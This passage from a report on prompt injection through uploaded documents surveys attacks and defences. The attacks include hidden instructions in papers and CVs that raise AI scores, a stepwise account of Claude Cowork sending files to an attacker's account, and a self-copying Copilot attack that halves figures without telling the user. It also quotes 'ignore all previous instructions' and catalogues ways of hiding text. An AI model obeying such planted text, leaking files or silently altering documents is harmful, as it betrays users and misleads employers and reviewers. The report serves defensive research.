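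Li and colleagues varied the attack on Gemini 3 Flash, using fewer than a hundred low-scoring ICLR 2023 papers. The instruction's wording mattered most. The original instruction raised the scores of 73.4% of papers. An instruction that also demanded a particular top score raised the scores of all of them, while one that only forbade the model to mention negatives raised the scores of 36.7%. Leaving out the original's opening command to ignore previous instructions increased the share from 73.4% to 84.8%. With so few papers, the difference might be due to chance, but it suggests that this command, the best-known phrase in prompt injection, adds nothing here. Repeating the instruction up to nine times didn't help either.

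Placement also had a large effect. An instruction at the bottom of the paper raised 91.1% of scores, compared with 73.4% at the top and 58.2% in the middle. But Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, found that instructions early in a manuscript consistently had more influence, and Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, found Gemini 3 Pro vulnerable to wordy instructions at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers.

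The software around the model may account for part of this disagreement. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots that work from extracted text commonly cut off the end of overlong documents, so an instruction on the last page might never reach the model. In an application that passes on the whole file, the last page may be the text closest to where the model starts its answer. No part of a document is safe enough for a developer to leave unchecked.

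Wanjura and colleagues report the most reassuring results of this group. In their April 2026 report, they ran roughly 40,000 trials in which models graded documents that contained hidden instructions. The instructions had a negligible effect on most frontier models, with the exception of Gemini 3 Pro, but older or smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. These results are broadly consistent with the table, since most of the models that Li and colleagues tested are the small, cheap versions in their families. A company with thousands of CVs to score also has the most reason to choose those versions.

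Earlier results show that the effect of a hidden instruction depends heavily on the score the document would have received without it. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, put a widely reported hidden instruction into 1,441 papers and found that the average rating rose by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. The topics of the reviews hardly changed. That average could reflect a rise of a third of a point for every paper, or of two points for roughly one paper in six. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a small test on two papers whose average scores were already 8.3 and 8 without any hidden text. An instruction to be positive had little room to raise these scores, and the model's reviews still included weaknesses despite an instruction to leave them out.

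What the template asks for also matters. Lin (2025) tested this informally in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* and found that hidden prompts did not alter the output when the request explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. A developer cannot simply ask for negative scores, but a template that requires specific criticisms before the score at least gives the model a task that conflicts with the planted instruction.

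### When the conference plants the instruction

Some of the highest success rates on commercial products come from people trying to protect peer review. A conference can hide an instruction in the papers it sends to reviewers. If a reviewer uploads the PDF to a chatbot and submits the answer, the review will contain a telltale phrase. This works the same way as an attack, except that the organisers plant the text.

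Ma and colleagues built such a system and tested it in more than 17,844 cases, using seven commercial chatbot set-ups and papers from 12 conferences and journals. Instructions to make the chatbot refuse or show a warning worked in up to 76% of cases, and instructions to insert a set phrase into the review worked in up to 84%. The researchers wrote the instructions and placed them inside the page's own drawing commands to make them harder to strip out than text in a separate block.

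These rates may overstate what a cheating author could achieve, because a model that would refuse an instruction to praise a bad paper may still follow a harmless request to use a certain phrase. But the rates do show that text in a document still affects the answers of commercial chatbots in 2026, even when the person who uploads the file has asked for something else.

Conferences have used hidden instructions in real peer review. Ma and colleagues report that ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, drew on these techniques when it rejected, without review, the submissions of 398 reviewers who had broken its rules. If hidden text exposed those reviewers, it must have steered the tools they used, which would make this some of the clearest evidence of successful injection outside a laboratory. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that the organisers of NeurIPS 2026 also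 hid instructions in the papers they sent out, and that scientists criticised them for it on social media.

### One chance in a hundred, many times over

A success rate of 1% can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

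for p = 0.01 and n = 100:   1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

The attacker fails only if every try fails. At 1% per try, the probability of 100 failures in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, which leaves 63% for one or more successes. Other combinations, in per cent:

| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63.2 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 63.4 | more than 99.9 |
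| 5% | 40.1 | 99.4 | more than 99.9 |

A tenfold improvement in a model's resistance therefore buys the defender about ten times as many tries before the risk is the same.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing published rates, so a rate is not enough to choose a model by unless the number of attempts is also known. Suppose one developer reports that attackers succeeded in 10% of test cases with ten tries at each, and another reports 1% with a single try. If the tries were independent, the two models are about equally resistant, because a 1.05% chance per try gives a 10% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

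Repeated attempts are seldom independent, so assuming independence can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a hidden instruction always works with one template in a hundred and never with the others. A test across many templates would give a success rate of 1%, but an attacker who sends the same file to one application 100 times still has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, because the application uses the same template each time.

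An attacker who changes the text after each failure can succeed far more often than the formula for independent tries predicts. Fifteen independent tries at the 0.67% success rate that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured for ordinary emails would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. Their attacking model, with up to 15 attempts per run, succeeded in 96.7% of runs.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the application. A job applicant usually gets one try per vacancy, while someone who uploads files to a chatbot can try many times. But if 100 applicants each send a CV with a 1% chance of manipulating the score, the employer has a 63% chance of at least one manipulated score. A document on a public website gets a new try each time someone gives it to an assistant. If the attacker has already tested the text on the same product, the victim receives only the version that works.

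### How common the hidden text is

Lin's commentary reports that 18 manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, were found in July 2025 to contain hidden instructions for AI reviewers. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, says the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 17. It adds that a simple search turned up plenty of examples, and that many researchers seemed to have copied the same English text from one another. Both counts come from searches for known kinds of text, so neither measures the share of papers that contain hidden instructions.

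Some authors regretted hiding the instructions, and one planned to withdraw the paper. Others had no regrets, and one called the text a trap for lazy reviewers who shouldn't be using AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the author's own interest. A trap only has to leave a recognisable trace in the review, as the conferences' own hidden phrases do, so it doesn't need to ask for praise. Li and colleagues note that ICLR's 2026 policy treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

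Research on hireEZ's files covered 196,682 real CVs, and Kingery reports that at least 1% of them, or roughly 2,000, contained hidden instructions. Of the total, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants with jobs and spanned 17 months. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant databases and spanned six and a half years. Kingery also reports that the practice is growing quickly as tutorials, templates and videos spread.

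Most of the affected CVs probably contained no command to the model. Mintz (2026), a law firm advising employers on the findings, says that more than 90% of the hidden content was data injection, which adds information rather than commands. If that share applies to the affected CVs, fewer than about 200 of the 196,682 CVs contained a command. The hidden content in the other affected CVs was closer to the false qualification that Maria Lindqvist might hide on hers.

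The boundary of prompt injection is not always sharp, and researchers draw it differently. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for subtle self-promotion that adds no qualification but aims to influence the model. Under that definition, a CV with no hidden text could count as an attack. Any prevalence figure depends on the definition and on the detector, which misses the kinds of injection it was not built to find.

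These numbers count attempts. They do not show how many applicants got an interview they would otherwise have missed.

### Wrong scores and disclosed prompts

The harm a steered model can do depends on what the application allows. The CV application can only return a number and a sentence, so the worst direct result is a wrong score. A wrong score still harms the applicants ranked below the manipulated CV, and real-world attempts are best documented for this kind of harm. Often the vendor has no flaw to fix, because the application received a document and scored it as designed. The response so far has come mostly from the institutions that receive the documents, such as ICLR with its misconduct rule.

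The harm from a disclosed prompt depends on what the developer put in it. Strangers obtained the prompt of the recruitment startup's Twitter bot in 2022. Disclosing a scoring template without secrets does little harm in itself, but an applicant who learned the exact criteria and the tags around the inserted CV could write a much better attack the next time. In the CV application, she couldn't see them because the model's reply goes to the employer. An application that sends automatic feedback to applicants would give her a way to see them.

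### Data that leaves with the answer

The potential harm is greater when an assistant can read both a stranger's document and the user's private files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Fortune (2025) reported that the attack bypassed protections meant to restrict users to their own files, potentially exposing emails, spreadsheets and chats. Microsoft said it had already fixed the problem, no customers were affected and they didn't need to do anything.

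A later entry, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21521* (2026), describes a flaw in Copilot in Word. The software did not properly neutralise escape, meta or control sequences, so an outsider could obtain information over a network if the user took some action. The flaw scores 7.4 out of 10 for severity, and Microsoft rates it critical. Microsoft has issued a fix, and the entry lists the flaw as not exploited.

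The security company PromptArmor published a fuller account of one such attack in January 2026. Two days earlier Anthropic had released a preview of Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work that can read and edit files in folders the user connects. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the steps:

1. The user connects a folder of confidential property documents, including loan estimates.
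2. The user uploads a Word file found online. It looks like a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude, but also contains a hidden passage in tiny white type.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the help of the skill.
4. The hidden passage tells Claude to send the largest available file to Anthropic's own file storage, using an access key that belongs to the attacker.
5. The file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

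Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which blocks connections to nearly all outside addresses but allows connections to Anthropic. The restriction checked that the file was going to a legitimate address, but not whose account would receive it. The user never had to approve the transfer.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku. In a separate test, a malicious guide for connecting two pieces of software led Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, to send out customer records through the same gap. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts it made, so its account shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works. Unlike a CV, the skill file was a document the user wanted Claude to follow, so the model had to tell wanted instructions from unwanted ones in the same file.

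The researcher Johann Rehberger reported the underlying weakness before Cowork existed. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery to October 2025, and PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged but did not fix it. Anthropic had warned Cowork's users not to give it access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Cowork is for people with no technical training, who can't be expected to recognise such actions, and that Anthropic was also encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. After the publication, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine. The published accounts describe researchers' tests, with no known victims.

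A similarly named Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, could leak data by a different route. Willison (2026) explained in May, in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, that the assistant could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Although the message stayed in the user's account, it could contain an image stored on an outside website, and opening the message made the mail program request that image. An attacker who had steered the assistant could make it put private information in the image's address, and the request would then send that information to the website. The information could include OneDrive links that let anyone who has them download the user's files.

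### Altered figures and text that copies itself

A malicious document can do more harm when the assistant it steers can write files as well as read them. The Hacker News describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy, the Norwegian data scientist who reported the attack on Copilot for Word. A user asks Copilot to draft a quarterly report from several sources, including a market analysis with hidden instructions. Copilot halves every financial figure in the draft and copies the full hidden text into it in white eight-point type, without telling the user about either change.

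Word strips colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so the model reads instructions in white text like any others. The instructions presented the copying command as a routine requirement for tracking sources, and the command to hide the text as a matter of readability.

Copilot can search a user's OneDrive for relevant material, so the user doesn't have to attach the malicious file. In Måløy's test, it picked up the market analysis from outside the folder that held the other sources. The attacker still needs to get the file into the victim's storage, and the file has to be relevant enough for the search to return it.

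The finished report now contains the hidden instructions. Måløy removed the original file and used the infected first-quarter report as a source for a second-quarter draft. Copilot again halved the figures and appended the hidden text. By then the instructions came from a colleague's ordinary internal document, which nobody would think to distrust, and their origin was harder to trace. The text spreads only when someone starts another draft or edit with Copilot and has an infected file among the sources.

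Microsoft's response shows how little a fix for one wording achieves:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| Early April | A new version of the editing feature stops the original wording, and a reworded attack works the same week |
| 14 July | Microsoft moves Copilot for Word to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | A modified attack works on GPT-5.6 |
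| 28 July | Måløy publishes, and the attack still works |

In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), Måløy says each fix made the attack harder, because the old text no longer worked unchanged. But he had also reported the general problem, and changing the wording or the requested action was enough to bring it back. The attempts calculation shows why this favours the attacker. Microsoft's fixes had to block every version Måløy could think of, because a single working version was enough for him to succeed.

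Måløy has not published the exact wording of the attack, and his disclosure reports no use of it against real victims. The Hacker News found no public vulnerability number or separate Microsoft advisory for it. Måløy recommends that users review attached documents before they start a draft and check the result before they share it. To catch halved figures, users have to compare the numbers with the sources, because nothing else in the report looks wrong.

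iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* lists two earlier findings by Måløy from the same year. In one, a web page made Copilot store an unwanted memory when the user asked for a summary, and the memory followed the user into later sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft repaired this for all customers. The other concerned outside emails that Outlook's Copilot read. They could shift meeting times in a daily summary or add internal material to a reply addressed to the attacker. An invented tool result could also make Copilot report that the organisation was under cyberattack, a forged boundary of the kind that Choi and colleagues tested. The repair for Outlook works only if an organisation has switched on the setting that labels external senders.

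### Files that do damage without steering the model

An uploaded file also passes through ordinary software before and after the model, and this software can fail even when the model behaves well. The oldest problem is with parsers, the programs that read the file. PDF and Office files are complicated, and a parser can crash or, in bad cases, run code that the file contains.

PromptArmor came across a mild example while testing Cowork. It gave Claude a file with a .pdf extension that contained only a few sentences of plain text. After Claude tried to read the file once, every later message in that conversation produced an error. The file contained no instructions, and Claude made no wrong decision. PromptArmor suggests an attacker could cause the same failure on purpose by steering Claude into creating such a file and then reading it.

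Documents can also cause harm by being very large. By Anthropic's per-page estimate, a thousand-page PDF contains 1.5 to 3 million text tokens, which someone has to pay for or cut down. Office files are compressed, so a limit on upload size alone won't catch a small file that unpacks into a much larger one.

A huge file can even push honest documents out of the prompt. Take the rule for ChatGPT Enterprise, with 55,000 tokens shared evenly and 55,000 in proportion to what remains. A report of 40,000 tokens fits completely when it is the only upload. If someone adds a file of a million tokens, the report gets 27,500 tokens from the first half and about 700 from the second:

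```
left over after the first half:   report 12,500    large file 972,500
report's share of second half:    55,000 × 12,500 / 985,000 ≈ 698
```

Nearly 12,000 tokens of the report are now available only through search, so a summary may leave them out even though nobody has told the model to ignore them.

Unsafe display is a risk after the model replies, because many applications show the reply as a formatted web page. Suppose a CV contains a link to an outside image and the model quotes the link in its one-sentence reason. If the application turns the reply into a page without checking it, the recruiter's browser will contact the outside website, revealing to its operator when someone read the CV and from which network. If the quoted text is a script, the browser may run it. This weakness is called cross-site scripting, and the usual remedy is to apply the HTML escaping described earlier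 to the model's output.

Microsoft repaired a flaw in Excel on 10 March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) explains that the flaw let an attacker hide a script in a spreadsheet, and that the script would run when software processed the file, without a click from the user. The law firm warns that assistants such as Copilot add to the risk. The script runs as ordinary code, so a model that ignored every instruction in the spreadsheet would not have stopped it.

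## Sanitising documents and detecting injected instructions

A developer can try to deal with a malicious document before the model reads it. Sanitising covers four rather different operations. Software can delete text that a reader cannot see. It can ignore the file's stored text and rebuild it from an image of the page. It can look for signs of an attack and block the file or send it to a person. Or a second model can delete whatever looks like an instruction. The table shows which forms of template escape each operation can address:

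| Operation | Forged boundary | Plain instruction | Misleading content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete hidden text | If hidden | If hidden | If hidden |
| Rebuild text from the page | If hidden | If hidden | If the page does not show it |
| Block suspicious files | If the detector recognises it | If the detector recognises it | Mostly if hidden |
| Delete instructions with a model | Often | Often | Rarely |

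Filtering hidden text, rebuilding the document and blocking it can all fail to stop a visible, plainly worded instruction. If Maria Lindqvist prints a request for full marks in ordinary black type below her education, a hidden-text filter will not remove it, and a copy rebuilt from the page will reproduce it. Blocking works only if a detector can distinguish her request from the instructions that harmless documents contain.

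### Deleting text that a reader cannot see

A hidden-text filter examines a PDF's drawing commands and drops text that would not show on the page. It needs a rule for each way of hiding text, and existing filters cover only some of them. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, the only public extraction tool in their comparison that is advertised as protecting against prompt injection in PDFs. In the configuration they used, it removed three of the eleven kinds of hidden text they tested: text of almost zero size, text squashed to zero height and text on a switched-off layer. It missed the other eight, including white text and text off the page. It also missed text altered through a font's ToUnicode table, a method that leaves no hidden text to remove.

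Kimi K2.6's service removed most hidden paragraphs that stood on their own but missed hidden characters on the same line as visible ones, such as three extra characters after a review code. An addition this small can do as much damage as a hidden paragraph. For example, a single hidden zero would turn Lindqvist's "2 years of Python" into "20 years of Python".

A stricter filter would delete text that is invisible for good reasons. Many scanned documents consist of page images with an invisible layer of recognised text, which lets people search and copy the words. Removing all invisible text from a CV in this form would leave no text to score.

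### Rebuilding the text from the page

Rendering each page as an image and reading it with OCR excludes text that does not appear in the image, however the attacker hid it. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against split-view PDFs if a service applies it consistently.

Gemini 3's web chat, which exposed none of their 25 gaps in one-page documents, did not hold up for longer ones. The researchers added harmless pages and kept the attack on the last page:

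| Length | Replaced text | Hidden text | Reading order | Font decoding | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 40 or 80 pages | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 pages | 3 of 3 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 21 of 25 |

The service probably switches from page images to text extraction somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. Liu and Ming suspect cost is the reason, but they could observe only the answers. The user gets no notice of the change, and an attacker who knows about it can trigger it by making the file longer. A developer who controls the conversion can avoid this by refusing files above a page limit instead of falling back to extraction. For CVs, the limit could be very low.

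OCR can also recover text that a person cannot see. *PhantomLint* reports that Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, can read slightly off-white text on a pure white background. An applicant could therefore add text that the recruiter cannot see but OCR still extracts. Blurring low-contrast areas before OCR makes this harder.

Rebuilding a document's text with OCR does not remove a forged role marker that is visible on the page. OCR outputs the marker's characters, and a tokenizer that converts those characters into a reserved token will still do so.

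### Comparing the page with the stored text

OCR can also serve as a check on the stored text, without replacing it. PhantomLint is a tool for PDF and HTML files that looks for hidden instructions in this way:

1. It divides the document's stored text into blocks and compares passages in each block with a list of ten phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "this candidate is well qualified". A language model measures similarity of meaning, so the wording need not match exactly.
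2. If a block contains a suspicious passage, the tool renders the smallest area of the page that holds the block and runs OCR on it.
3. It treats words that are in the stored text but missing from the OCR result as hidden.
4. It raises an alert if the hidden words overlap with the suspicious passage.

Since the tool only compares the two versions of the text, it does not need to know whether an applicant used white type, a blank font or a picture placed over the words. Checking for suspicious phrases first also limits the amount of OCR. The evaluation covered 3,402 documents:

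| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Papers accepted at the ICML 2025 conference | 3,257 | 3 false alarms |
| Real documents with a hidden instruction | 113 | All found |
| Real documents with a visible instruction | 6 | No alerts |
| Test files with hidden instructions | 26 | All found |

The false-alarm rate on the conference papers was about 0.09%. All three false alarms came from OCR errors next to phrases that resembled an instruction. Two involved letters outside the English alphabet, and the third involved a long passage in very small type. The rate may be higher for CVs because they contain names and places from many languages.

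The perfect detection rate is less informative because most of the 113 documents came from Google searches for phrases known from hidden instructions, several of which are also on the tool's list. The searches would rarely have turned up documents with unfamiliar wording, which the tool is most likely to miss. The conference papers do not show how reliably the tool detects hidden instructions either. The organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but the tool found none in the published versions, and nobody checked whether the authors had removed them or the tool had missed them.

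PhantomLint ignores visible instructions by design, because otherwise it would flag any paper about prompt injection. It would miss most hidden qualifications, since a false claim of five years of Python experience resembles none of the ten phrases on its list. In real CVs, hidden qualifications are far more common than hidden instructions. A developer could drop the phrase list and flag any text in the file that isn't visible on the page, but then any OCR error could cause a false alarm.

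The check is also slow. On a 2021 laptop, it took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds for the generally shorter real documents. At 44 seconds each, 10,000 CVs would take one such laptop about five days.

### Looking for traces in the file

A detector can save most of that time by examining the file's structure for traces of hiding, such as text drawn outside the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built the CrackedPDFs benchmark to test how well this works. They generated one-page documents from 14 templates, including handouts, memos, forms, invoices and course outlines. To copies of these, they added hidden instructions, such as telling the model to reveal the system prompt or slant a summary. The hiding methods included white, tiny and invisible text, on and off the page.

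The benchmark has 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 contain an injection. The rest are clean originals and matched harmless variants. The variants are meant to stop a detector from learning to recognise side effects of the software that made the files. For the same reason, the researchers kept all versions of a document together when they split the files into training and test sets.

They scored detectors by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of injected files that the detector finds:

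```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The test set had 2,919 files, a third of them injected:

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Hybrid of file structure and extracted text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost, on file structure alone | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression, on file structure alone | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, on extracted text alone | 0.390 |

PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, had a recall of 0.252, so it missed about three out of four injected files. Its recall and F1 together imply that about 86% of its alerts were correct. File structure alone was not enough either. The hybrid detector, which used both text and file structure, did far better than any detector that used only one of them.

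Another text-only detector, based on word frequencies, got a perfect score because it had learned to recognise the fixed markers that the researchers' software put around every hidden instruction. The researchers discounted this result and removed the markers from the hybrid detector's input. Developers who read about a perfect detector should find out whether the researchers checked for a similar flaw.

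The hybrid detector did less well on some hiding methods that were absent from its training. When the hidden message was an acrostic, spelled out by the initial letters of a text, the detector rated the injected file as more suspicious than its harmless partner in only 42.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With microglyph steganography, it ranked every pair correctly, but its F1 was low when the researchers compared these files with all the harmless ones. An acrostic is probably a weak attack, since a model has to notice and decode it, but the result shows that a high score on some hiding methods is little evidence that a detector will catch a new one.

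Liu and Ming wrote a scanner with fixed rules for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the page. The scanner averaged less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same computer. It recognises all 25 of their gaps, but they wrote its rules to detect those gaps. It also flagged five of seven samples from a public attack toolkit, missing one that used metadata and one that used zero-width characters.

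To measure false findings, they ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. The table shows the percentage of files flagged, first for any finding and then for findings that the scanner rates as high-confidence:

| Family | Web, any | Web, high | Academic, any | Academic, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Replaced text | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hidden text | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
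| Changed reading order | 1.53 | 0.00 | 3.08 | 0.00 |
| Font-decoding fallback | 0.24 | 0.24 | 6.81 | 6.81 |

The high figure for fonts comes mostly from PDFs made with LaTeX, a typesetting system many scientists use. These PDFs often contain Type 3 fonts without a ToUnicode table, a construction that an attacker can also exploit. The researchers inspected 30 of these findings at random, and all were harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer check, such as a comparison with the rendered page, and advise against blocking files based on its findings alone.

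### What an alert is worth

A detector's false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. In the CrackedPDFs test, the hybrid detector found 971 of 973 injected files, a recall of 99.8%. It also raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files, a rate of 4.0%. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 CVs and 1% of them contain an injection, about the share reported for hireEZ's files. If the detector performs as it did in the test, the result is

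```
true alerts:     100 × 971/973     ≈ 100
false alerts:  9,900 × 78/1,946    ≈ 397

share of alerts that are correct:  100 / (100 + 397) ≈ 20%
```

In the test set, 93% of alerts were correct because a third of the files contained injected instructions. Among the employer's CVs, four out of five alerts are for applicants who did nothing wrong. The alerts are still useful if a recruiter opens every flagged file, because she has to check about 500 CVs instead of 10,000. But if the software rejects flagged applicants automatically, it turns away nearly 400 innocent people to catch 100 others.

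For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%. At PhantomLint's false-alarm rate on conference papers, only about nine of the 9,900 harmless CVs would cause an alert, though PhantomLint would probably find fewer of the injected ones.

These numbers could be higher or lower for real files. The 4.0% is an average over two very different groups of harmless files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian report 95.9% accuracy on the 973 injected files and 973 matched harmless variants, which means about 80 errors. If they used the same alert threshold throughout, two of these errors were missed injections and nearly all the others were false alarms on the variants. The detector would then have flagged about 8% of the variants and almost none of the other harmless files. An employer whose applicants send clean, simple PDFs might see very few false alarms.

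The detector's false positive rate on real CVs is uncertain, because all the harmless files in the benchmark came from one generator and none was a CV. Real CVs come from word processors, design programs, recruitment websites and scanners, and some have icon fonts or invisible text layers. Recall is just as uncertain, because the benchmark's hidden texts are instructions, not extra qualifications, and an applicant who knows about the detector can choose a hiding method it handles badly.

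Blocking does more harm when one task involves many texts. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that stopped an assistant as soon as it found a suspected injection in a tool's output. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 69% to 7%. An assistant may read ten or twenty texts for one task, and a single false alarm ends it. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection about long files, since one injected sentence can deprive the user of an entire 50-page financial report.

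### Deleting only the instructions

The fourth operation is meant to delete only the attack and keep the rest of the document. It is the only one of the four designed to handle a visible, plainly worded instruction.

Fixed rules can handle simple cases without a model. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a rule-based sanitiser that removes forged role headers and replaces imitation chat messages, including their text, with an inert marker. It also deletes text that addresses the assistant about its task or dictates a tool call. Another rule, aimed at misleading content, removes any claim that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account number. This could prevent fraud, but it would also remove a true notice from a supplier who has changed banks.

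When *SPILLWAY*'s sanitiser finds a clause addressed to the assistant, it deletes everything from there to the end of that tool's output, so an instruction in the first line of a CV would cause it to delete the rest of the CV. One of the sanitiser's rules also recognises the standard wrapper that a test benchmark puts around its injections, which can improve results on the benchmark without helping against an attacker who uses different wording.

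A model can recognise many more wordings of injected instructions. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to copy a document without its injected instructions. In their example, a CV has a line between education and experience that tells the model screening candidates to call this one the best fit. The filter should return the CV without that line.

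The filter is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, trained using 19,000 ordinary tasks that came with data. Instructions from other tasks were inserted into the data, a fifth at the start, a fifth at the end and the rest at random positions, and the model learned to output the original data. The training set also included clean data, which the filter had to copy unchanged.

A filter that regenerates the document can also add text to it. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes deleted an injection and then invented a continuation, which in a CV might be a job the applicant never had. The researchers reduced the problem by training the filter on texts that broke off abruptly, so it learned to stop where the data stopped. A developer can also use an ordinary software check to confirm that the filtered text contains only words from the original, in the original order.

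### What the filters remove by mistake

DataFilter receives both the document and the task, because whether an instruction belongs in the text depends on the task. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against a version trained to receive only the document, but that version deleted every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones such as the items in an AgentDojo email listing things to do that week. It would remove even more of a coffee machine manual, which consists mostly of instructions.

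DataFilter reduced performance much less when its input included the task. GPT-4o completed 79.4% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with the filter and 81.4% without it. The filter added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds per task. But it works poorly with very long prompts, so a developer may have to give it a short version of the task. In the CV application, that might mean leaving out most of the job description, including details the filter might need to judge what is relevant.

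CommandSans, by Das and colleagues, removes instructions addressed to an AI and keeps those addressed to people. In their training example, an email asks John to send his application and pay a fee, then tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements. CommandSans keeps the requests to John and removes the instruction to the assistant. It uses a small model that only labels whether each token is part of an instruction to an AI. This model cannot follow instructions, so an attacker cannot order it to stop labelling, though it can still label text wrongly.

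On AgentDojo, the better of two versions of the filter lowered attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% against GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 84.5% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 88.7% without it, a difference of four tasks out of 97. GPT-4o completed eight more tasks with the filter, which suggests that such differences are partly due to chance.

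This approach leaves the coffee machine manual intact because its instructions address people. But the filter would delete the contents of a file that a user wants an assistant to follow, such as a Claude skill, and could remove quoted examples from a paper on prompt injection. An attacker can also evade the filter by addressing instructions to a human. For example, a model acting as a recruiter may still obey a line in a CV that tells recruiters to award full marks.

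Datta and colleagues' method, SONAR, looks for sentences that do not fit the task. It uses a model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For each sentence in the document, SONAR calculates

```
a = P(task implies sentence) − P(task contradicts sentence)
c = P(sentence contradicts task)

suspicion = z(c) + z(−a)
```

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations from the document's own average. A sentence becomes a starting point for deletion if its suspicion is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. SONAR also removes neighbouring sentences that conflict with the task or are closely tied to that sentence. Comparing each sentence with the rest of its document helps detect mildly worded injections. In a technical manual where most sentences have a contradiction score of 0.02, an injected command scoring 0.20 stands out, although a fixed limit of 0.50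 would miss it.

Some injected instructions don't contradict the task, such as a request to answer in German during a translation task. SONAR therefore adds every sentence that reads like a command to its starting points, so it would probably cut steps from the manual too.

Datta and colleagues report attack success close to zero on three sets of tests with older open models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. However, SONAR deletes the most suspicious sentence even if none stands out, so a clean document can lose a sentence. The researchers consider this loss negligible for the tasks they tested, but for Lindqvist it might be the only sentence that mentions SQL.

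Developers can choose whether to delete the passages a detector flags. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a defence that checks every input for injected tokens but makes removing them optional. In recruitment, showing the suspicious passage to a person may be fairer than scoring a silently edited CV. Filtering can also happen outside the application. *PISanitizer* (2025), a method for long inputs, allows for users who sanitise a downloaded document before asking a model to summarise it.

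Apart from special rules like *SPILLWAY*'s, these methods do little about misleading content. If Lindqvist's CV falsely states that the hiring manager has already rated her the strongest candidate, the statement is relevant and contains no command for a filter to detect.

### When the attacker knows about the filter

The low success rates above mostly come from fixed attacks not adapted to the filter. Wang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, first writing some by hand, including messages that addressed DataFilter by name and presented the malicious instruction as the cleaned data. The handwritten attacks succeeded in at most 1% of cases.

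They then used a much stronger attack from a study that had already broken many kinds of defence. In this attack, a capable language model repeatedly rewrites the injection and keeps the versions that work best. The table compares it with the most successful of four fixed attacks on AgentDojo, in per cent:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Best fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
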